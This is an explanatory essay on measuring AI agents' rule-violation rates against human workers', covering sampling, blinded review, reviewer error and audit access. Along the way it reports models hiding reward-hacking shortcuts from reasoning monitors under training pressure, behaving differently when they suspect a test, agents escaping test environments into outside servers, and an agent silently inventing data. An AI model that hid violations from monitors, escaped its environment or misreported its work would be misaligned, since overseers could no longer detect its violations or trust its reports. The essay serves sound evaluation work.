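Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, or explain their choice afterwards. A monitor can search this text for signs of a violation, so the text serves as a kind of self-report.

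In the purchasing study, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 recommendations of uncertified suppliers. The other 4% were silent violations, which gave only reasons such as price or delivery time. But this average includes many runs in which an employee pressed the agent to ignore the rule, and silent violations were rare in those. In the basic runs, which had no such pressure, 7% to 27% of violations were silent, depending on the model. A monitor that relied on mentions of the rule would therefore miss more than 4% of violations in routine purchases.

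Written reasoning can also reveal violations that other checks miss. In the vending-machine study, the judge found 69 emails that passed both the content check and the fact check even though the senders' reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. But the reasoning confirmed bad intent in only 33 of the 218 flagged emails for which it was available. The researchers had only summaries of the models' reasoning, so they may have missed some cases.

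Training can make this kind of self-report less complete. Google studied how often a model took shortcuts, and how often it mentioned them, during a training run that put direct pressure on its written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

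Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start of training and 126 at the end. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning would find 89 at the start and 80 at the end. It would report a 10% fall when shortcuts had risen by 26%. A monitor that searched for particular words would report a much larger fall.

This was a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the drop.

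### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test could behave differently in it, like a restaurant that knows when the inspector is coming. Suppose a model's written reasoning mentions a possible test in 90% of runs.

Finding that a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs wouldn't prove that the suspicion changes its behaviour. If the model breaks a rule in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't, the measured violation rate is about 5%, far below the 30% rate for runs without suspicion. If the rate is 2% whether or not it suspects a test, the measured rate is right and the suspicion doesn't distort it.

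We would also need to know how often the model suspects it is being tested during real work. If it does in 90% of real tasks too, its suspicion hardly distinguishes tests from real use, and the two violation rates could be similar. If it almost never does, the test may measure behaviour that users rarely see.

Comparing runs within the test that show suspicion with those that don't would not settle the question. Only about 100 of 1,000 runs would show no suspicion, and those might involve more realistic or less tempting scenarios. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down.

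If a model recognises that it is being tested, its measured violation rate can be too low or too high. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks look like a hacking competition, because each asks for a secret code in a standard format. A model that recognises the format might be more careful than it would be with a real client, or it might treat the task as a game and cross limits that it would otherwise respect. Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing assistant in a simulated office chat to make the task look less like a test, though a model might still recognise a realistic setting as simulated.

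### Disclosed incidents and real use

Incidents that AI developers disclose show what agents have done outside the limits of a planned test. Caldwell and colleagues allude to a case where an agent broke out of its isolated test environment and gained access to outside servers. One such incident proves that a kind of violation can happen.

It is much harder to learn from incidents how often violations happen. The public hears about one only if somebody notices it and the developer then decides to disclose it, so

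incidents disclosed = violations × share noticed × share of those disclosed

Suppose two developers' agents each carry out 10 million tasks. The first developer's agents commit 40 serious violations. The developer notices half of them and discloses 80% of those, or 16 incidents. The second developer's agents commit 200 serious violations, but the developer notices only 10% of them and discloses 20% of those, or 4 incidents. Judged by disclosed incidents, the first developer's agents appear four times worse, though their violation rate is one-fifth as high.

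Even a complete list of incidents would not give a violation rate without the number of tasks the agents carried out. The number of incidents also depends on how they are counted, since a break-in by 100 agents could be recorded as one incident or 100.

A random sample of real tasks would avoid both the choice of scenarios and the selective disclosure of incidents, but none of the studies described here uses one. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent that businesses were already using, but a program generated the conversations and deliberately included many difficult ones, such as customers who cancel orders or have complicated dietary needs. The researchers expect the automatic check to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary conversations, and they leave a test on live traffic to future work.

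## Measuring an AI agent's compliance rate on the same terms as people's

A few developers already draw random samples of their agents' real work. At Meta, *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 42,920 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent over five weeks. An AI classifier judged that the agent had failed to follow instructions in 16% of them. The researchers required at least 80% of a classifier's flags to be correct, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. If 80% of these flags were correct and the classifier caught 60% of the failures, the true rate would be about 21%.

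Nanda and colleagues classified only the agent's sessions, so there is no human rate to compare with the 16%. A fair comparison needs people who do the same work as the agent, and reviewers who judge both the same way. Expense claims are a convenient example, because a company can have an AI agent approve some of them and clerks approve the rest.

### The rule and the chances to break it

Suppose the company's rule is that nobody may approve a claim above $75 without an itemised receipt. Before anyone reviews a claim, the company should write down what counts as a violation. It has to decide, for example, whether a credit card slip is an itemised receipt, and whether a receipt that arrives after approval is good enough. Doubtful cases should go to a panel whose members don't know who handled the claim.

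Even trained reviewers will disagree about some cases. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts to rate 120 descriptions of fictional AI systems from 1 to 5 for compliance with the EU's AI Act, with three experts rating each description. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and one credit-scoring system got ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one harsher than the rest and one more lenient. If the harsh one had reviewed only an agent's work and the lenient one only clerks' work, the agent would have looked worse just because of who reviewed it. Each reviewer should therefore get claims from both the agent and the clerks.

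The company also has to count how many chances the agent and the clerks each had to break the rule. Say the agent handles 10,000 claims above $75, of which 500 lack a receipt, and it approves 25 of those. Clerks handle another 10,000, of which 2,000 lack a receipt, and approve 60 of those. The agent's violation rate is lower across all claims (0.25% against 0.6%) but higher among claims without a receipt (5% against 3%). The rate across all claims measures how often the company makes a bad payment, while the rate among claims without a receipt is closer to a measure of conduct.

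Anyone who rejects every claim will never break this rule, so the company should also count wrongful rejections. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) does this by giving some tasks a "safe twin". For example, one twin matches the original task except that staff really have approved the 20% credit. Refusing a safe twin counts as a violation.

### Choosing the claims

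The sampling frame should come from the company's claims and payment records, because the agent's own logs may leave out claims that it abandoned or passed to a person.

A large sample doesn't make up for gaps in the sampling frame. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but its frame left out ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls OpenAI's models directly, and conversations with file attachments. The misbehaviour rates it reports are therefore weak evidence about an agent that reads attached receipts for a business.

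Sampling finished work avoids most of the problem of agents that recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs from every conventional test suite as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. To treat clerks equally, the company should sample claims they have already approved, without telling them in advance which weeks the sample will cover.

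Assigning incoming claims at random to the agent or a clerk is the surest way to make the two groups comparable, because both then get the same mix of easy and difficult claims, apart from chance differences. If the agent passes a difficult claim to a clerk, the result should still count toward the agent's group. Otherwise the agent could lower its noncompliance rate by handing over difficult claims. The company then draws, say, 3,000 claims at random from each group.

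Where random assignment isn't possible, the company has to compare like with like. In this hypothetical example, the agent gets mostly simple claims:

| | Violations on simple claims | Violations on complex claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clerks | 3 of 300 (1%) | 56 of 700 (8%) | 59 of 1,000 (5.9%) |

The clerks have the higher overall rate even though they do better on both kinds of claim. We can remove the effect of the mix by applying each group's rates to the same workload. Of the 2,000 claims, 60% are simple, so the agent's adjusted rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%, and the clerks' is 3.8%.

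The company should define difficulty from features of the claim, before it knows who made mistakes. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, did this for 47 simulated cases in which an AI agent helps a patient obtain care. They scored each case on things like delays, hidden contacts and missing permissions, without using the models' results. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both succeeded without breaking a procedural rule in 52.5% of runs. But Grok did better on light cases (93% against 74%) and Opus on standard ones (76% against 64%), while both managed 29% on hard ones. If half of the cases had been light, 30% standard and 20% hard, Grok would have been ahead by 71% to 66%. (There were only nine light cases, so chance could explain much of Grok's lead on them.)

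Some claims that are easy for a clerk are hard for an agent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes an agent that struggled to read bills stored as images, a task human workers find trivial, and filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers. The company should therefore group claims by whether the receipt is an image, even though a clerk would barely notice the difference.

Both groups also need to be large enough to compare their rates. Hui and colleagues divided the people in their copyright study among 12 combinations of task and prompt, with about 15 people in each. Nobody who chose an image for a web page after a reminder about copyright picked a copyrighted one. But with 15 people, that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 18%, well above the best model's 10%.

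### The same records for both

An AI agent usually leaves a much fuller record than a clerk. Its log may show every file it opened and when. If an employee adds a missing receipt the day after approval, the log shows that the agent approved the claim without it, while a clerk's file may look complete.

Reviewers can also use logs to see how a violation came about. Hui and colleagues examined 100 of their AI agents' violations and found that in about 45% of them, the agent had never opened the data containing the copyright notice. If a person had chosen the image, reviewers would have to rely on that person's account of what they had checked.

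Better records alone can make the published rates differ. If the agent and the clerks each break the rule on 4% of claims, and reviewers catch 90% of the agent's violations but only 50% of the clerks', the company will report 3.6% for the agent and 2% for the clerks.

To avoid this, reviewers should get the same documents for every claim, such as the claim form, the receipts, the approval and any written explanation. They will miss some of the agent's violations that its log would have revealed. The company can look for those in a separate review of the logs, but it should keep the logs out of the comparison unless it has equally good records for clerks.

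Reviewers need an agent's reasoning more for some rules than for others. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a public collection of chats to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in ChatGPT. For misbehaviour other than banned content, the predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average when the judge model had access to the models' reasoning, and 4.0 when it didn't. For concealed uncertainty, though, removing the reasoning roughly tripled the error. A reviewer can check for a receipt without the agent's reasoning, but might need it to show that the agent knowingly approved a false claim.

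Even when a reviewer can read an agent's reasoning, it doesn't always reveal noncompliance. The agent that invented numbers for the bills didn't mention doing so in its reasoning, so a reviewer would have had to compare the spreadsheet with the bills to find out.

Reviewers also shouldn't know whether a person or the agent handled each claim. Removing names won't be enough if the agent writes long explanations in a recognisable style, so the company should put all explanations into a standard format before the review. It can then ask reviewers to guess who handled each claim. If half of the claims came from the agent and reviewers guess correctly about half the time, they can't tell the agent's work from people's.

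Finally, reviewers should judge both groups' claims in the same weeks and in mixed order, because standards can drift. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a study of training methods, reports an apparent gap of 0.083 that shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both sides together. It also publishes no overall rate if its AI grader fails on any case, so that missing verdicts can't be counted as good behaviour. A company could be less strict, but it should at least report how many claims went unreviewed.

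### How often the reviewers are wrong

A second reviewer should check a random part of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. When violations are rare, the reviewers' rate of agreement is a poor measure of accuracy because they would often agree by chance. The two people who labelled ordering conversations for Zhang and colleagues agreed on 90% of them, but would have agreed on 74% by chance alone.

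Two AI reviewers are a risky substitute for two people, because they tend to notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. Criticisms overlapped in 21% of comparisons between two AI reviewers, but in only 3% of comparisons between two people. If two AI reviewers also miss the same violations, comparing their findings will make both look more accurate than they are. Pairing an AI reviewer with a person may work better, since about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had.

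The company should also slip altered files with known violations into the reviewers' pile, but exclude them from the published rate. A random set of claims contains too few violations to measure sensitivity precisely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for example, simulates checking a judge model against human labels for about 20, 100 or 200 randomly chosen cases out of 2,000. If 3% of claims break the rule, even 200 random claims would include only about six violations.

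Compliant claims that look suspicious, like the safe twins, help test whether reviewers raise false alarms. But reviewers will probably wrongly flag these more often than ordinary compliant claims, so to estimate specificity for the whole sample, the company also needs ordinary claims that the panel has confirmed as compliant.

Reviewer error should be estimated separately for the agent's claims and the clerks' claims. Suppose the agent breaks the rule on 4% of claims and clerks on 5%, and reviewers catch 90% of the agent's violations and 60% of the clerks', with no false alarms. Reviewers will then find violations on 3.6% of the agent's claims and 3% of the clerks'. If the company tests reviewers on planted violations, half typical of the agent and half typical of clerks, it will estimate a single detection rate of 75%. Correcting both raw rates with that figure gives 4.8% for the agent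 and 4% for clerks, so the agent will still look worse even though it breaks the rule less often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can reverse comparisons between AI models too. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so the distortion grows as that quantity approaches zero. When a judge model assessed answers to biology questions, the quantity was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's.

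The published interval should allow for uncertainty about the reviewers as well as the sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that does both. In the notation used earlier, with n claims reviewed, m₁ known violations and m₀ known compliant claims,

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − v)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + v²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)

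Suppose reviewers flag 90 of 3,000 claims, a raw rate of 3%. They also catch 60 of 100 planted violations and correctly pass 495 of 500 compliant claims. Corrected for the reviewers' errors, the rate is 3.4%, with a standard error of 0.94 percentage points. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 5.2%. The interval for the raw rate is narrower, from 2.4% to 3.7%, because it ignores those errors.

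Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from measuring specificity on only 500 compliant claims. Checking another 1,500 compliant claims would reduce the standard error to 0.70 points, while reviewing another 3,000 ordinary claims would reduce it only to 0.87. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then adding whichever kind of case would narrow the interval most.

Corrected intervals can be very wide. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often AI models agreed with authoritarian statements, and allowed for uncertainty about its judge models. The corrected rate for one model, EuroLLM 9B, was 52%, with an interval of 33% to 100%. Publishing the raw rate alongside the corrected one lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction.

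### When violations are rare

In the table, reviewers have a sensitivity of 60% and flag 90 of 3,000 claims, a raw rate of 3%. With a raw rate this low, the estimate depends heavily on specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected violation rate | Real violations among the 90 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.4% | About 61 |
| 98% | 1.7% | About 31 |
| 97% | 0% | None |

Few companies could measure specificity precisely enough to choose between these rows. A company could instead have the panel recheck all 90 flagged claims, which takes much less work than reviewing thousands more. If the panel confirms 61 violations, the confirmed rate is 2.03%, and dividing by the 60% detection rate gives 3.4%.

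If reviewers find no violations, the company can still calculate an upper limit on the true violation rate. With n independent claims and a true rate p, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, or about 0.1% for 3,000 claims. This assumes reviewers detect every violation. If they detect only 60%, the limit rises to 0.1%/0.6, or about 0.17%.

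The number of claims needed to rule out rarer violations quickly becomes impractical. To put the limit at 1 in 10,000 with 60% sensitivity, reviewers would have to check 50,000 claims and find no violations. Automated graders make larger samples possible, but even large samples can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

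Sampling more heavily where violations are likely can help, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends it for rare but important cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. The expense company could review every claim above $75 with no attachment, plus a random sample of the rest to find defective receipts. It would then have to weight the results to estimate an overall rate.

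### Copies, versions and operators

The calculations above treat claims as independent, but copies of one model share its faults. If one copy accepts a hotel's booking confirmation as a receipt, the others probably will too. Reviewing 30 such claims tells the company less than reviewing 30 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of m similar claims,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

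effective sample size = number of claims / design effect

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if claims in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same result. Suppose the 3,000 claims involve 100 kinds of receipt, with 30 claims each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 3,000 claims give about as much information as 770 independent ones. If reviewers find no violations, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.39%. With a sensitivity of 60%, it rises to 0.65%.

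Published intervals show how much this can matter. Vasudevan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 47 cases and reported a 52.5% success rate, with an interval of 41.8% to 63.1%. Treating the 141 runs as independent would give about 44% to 61%. The difference implies a design effect of about 1.7, so the runs provided about as much information as 84 independent ones. Li and colleagues studied AI agents that ran vending-machine businesses and found misconduct in 12.6% of 2,583 emails, with an interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. That interval is about three times as wide as it would be if the emails were independent, which implies a design effect of about 9. The emails therefore provided only about as much information as 280 independent ones.

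Rerunning an agent on the same claims creates the same problem. Running it 100 times on each of 30 claims produces 3,000 results, but with a ρ of 0.5 they provide only about as much information as 59 independent ones. Reruns can show whether the agent makes a particular mistake always or only sometimes. A clerk can't repeat a claim without remembering it, so the comparison should use the clerk's and the agent's first attempts. Reporting only the best of several runs would understate the agent's noncompliance rate.

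Clerks' results are also clustered, because some clerks are more careless than others. With 30 clerks, 100 claims each and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is about 3. But a company can measure how much its 30 clerks vary, whereas reviewing more claims from a single AI model doesn't show how other models would behave.

The same model can also behave differently for another operator. Many of the models that Hui and colleagues tested chose copyrighted images substantially more often when the files had no copyright notices. Similarly, one company might show its agent every receipt, while another shows it only a summary. To estimate a rate for expense agents in general, researchers would have to sample operators too. For that purpose, 150 claims from each of 20 companies would be more informative than 3,000 from one.

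New model versions appear faster than most agencies finish a study. The four deployments that Williams and colleagues examined all took place between August 2025 and March 2026. A company that samples claims for three months and reviews them for another two may publish a rate for a model it no longer uses. A new model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. At Meta, failures to follow instructions were less common with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%), but endless loops were more common (3.6% against 2.2%).

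Rates can change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's instructions for the models may explain some of the variation. The company should record the model version and its instructions with every claim, and report a separate rate for each version with enough claims.

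The company could also test a new version on old claims before using it. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Across all the models they studied, the predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates later seen in real use. But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. Replaying old claims is a useful early check, but the company still needs a fresh sample of real ones.

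### Privacy, access, disputed rules and cost

Expense claims can reveal an employee's medical appointments or travel companions. Removing names and limiting who can see the files would reduce the harm, and the company needs to publish only the rates. Letting people opt out would protect them further, but the sampling frame would then omit their claims. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and people who refuse may use ChatGPT differently.

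Public data can't yet replace private records of agents' work. The public chats that Sheahan and Carroll used for their predictions are mostly short conversations from 2023 and 2024. The prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the other kinds.

Companies also resist giving outside auditors access, citing trade secrets as well as privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

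An auditor may be able to measure a model's violation rate without access to its internal workings. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, auditors who estimated how differently a model treated two groups benefited more from extra data and computing power than from internal access. Such access mattered most for detecting a developer who had replaced the model's real answer with another. For expense claims, the auditor could guard against altered records by drawing the sample and checking it against bank payments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends secure environments where auditors can work with sensitive material without removing it.

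Legal disputes are harder to resolve, but the company can show how much they affect the violation rate. If reviewers find 60 clear violations in 3,000 claims and another 30 that depend on a disputed reading of the rule, the company can report a raw rate of 2% to 3%. If either the agent or the clerks handled most of the disputed claims, the comparison between them may depend on which reading is right.

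The time that reviewing takes may be the most common reason not to do any of this. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing 6,000 expense claims once would take 950 hours. A judge model could screen the claims first, though some models are too lenient. When Marino and colleagues had AI models rate the descriptions that the legal experts had rated, o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the median expert in 54% of cases and a lower one in 2%.

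People therefore still have to check a random sample of the claims that the judge model passes. If it flags 300 of the 6,000 claims, reviewing those and a random 600 of the other 5,700 would take about 140 hours. Each sampled claim represents 9.5 of the passed claims, so if reviewers find two violations in the sample, the estimate is 19 among all 5,700. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 68, and narrowing it would take more human review.
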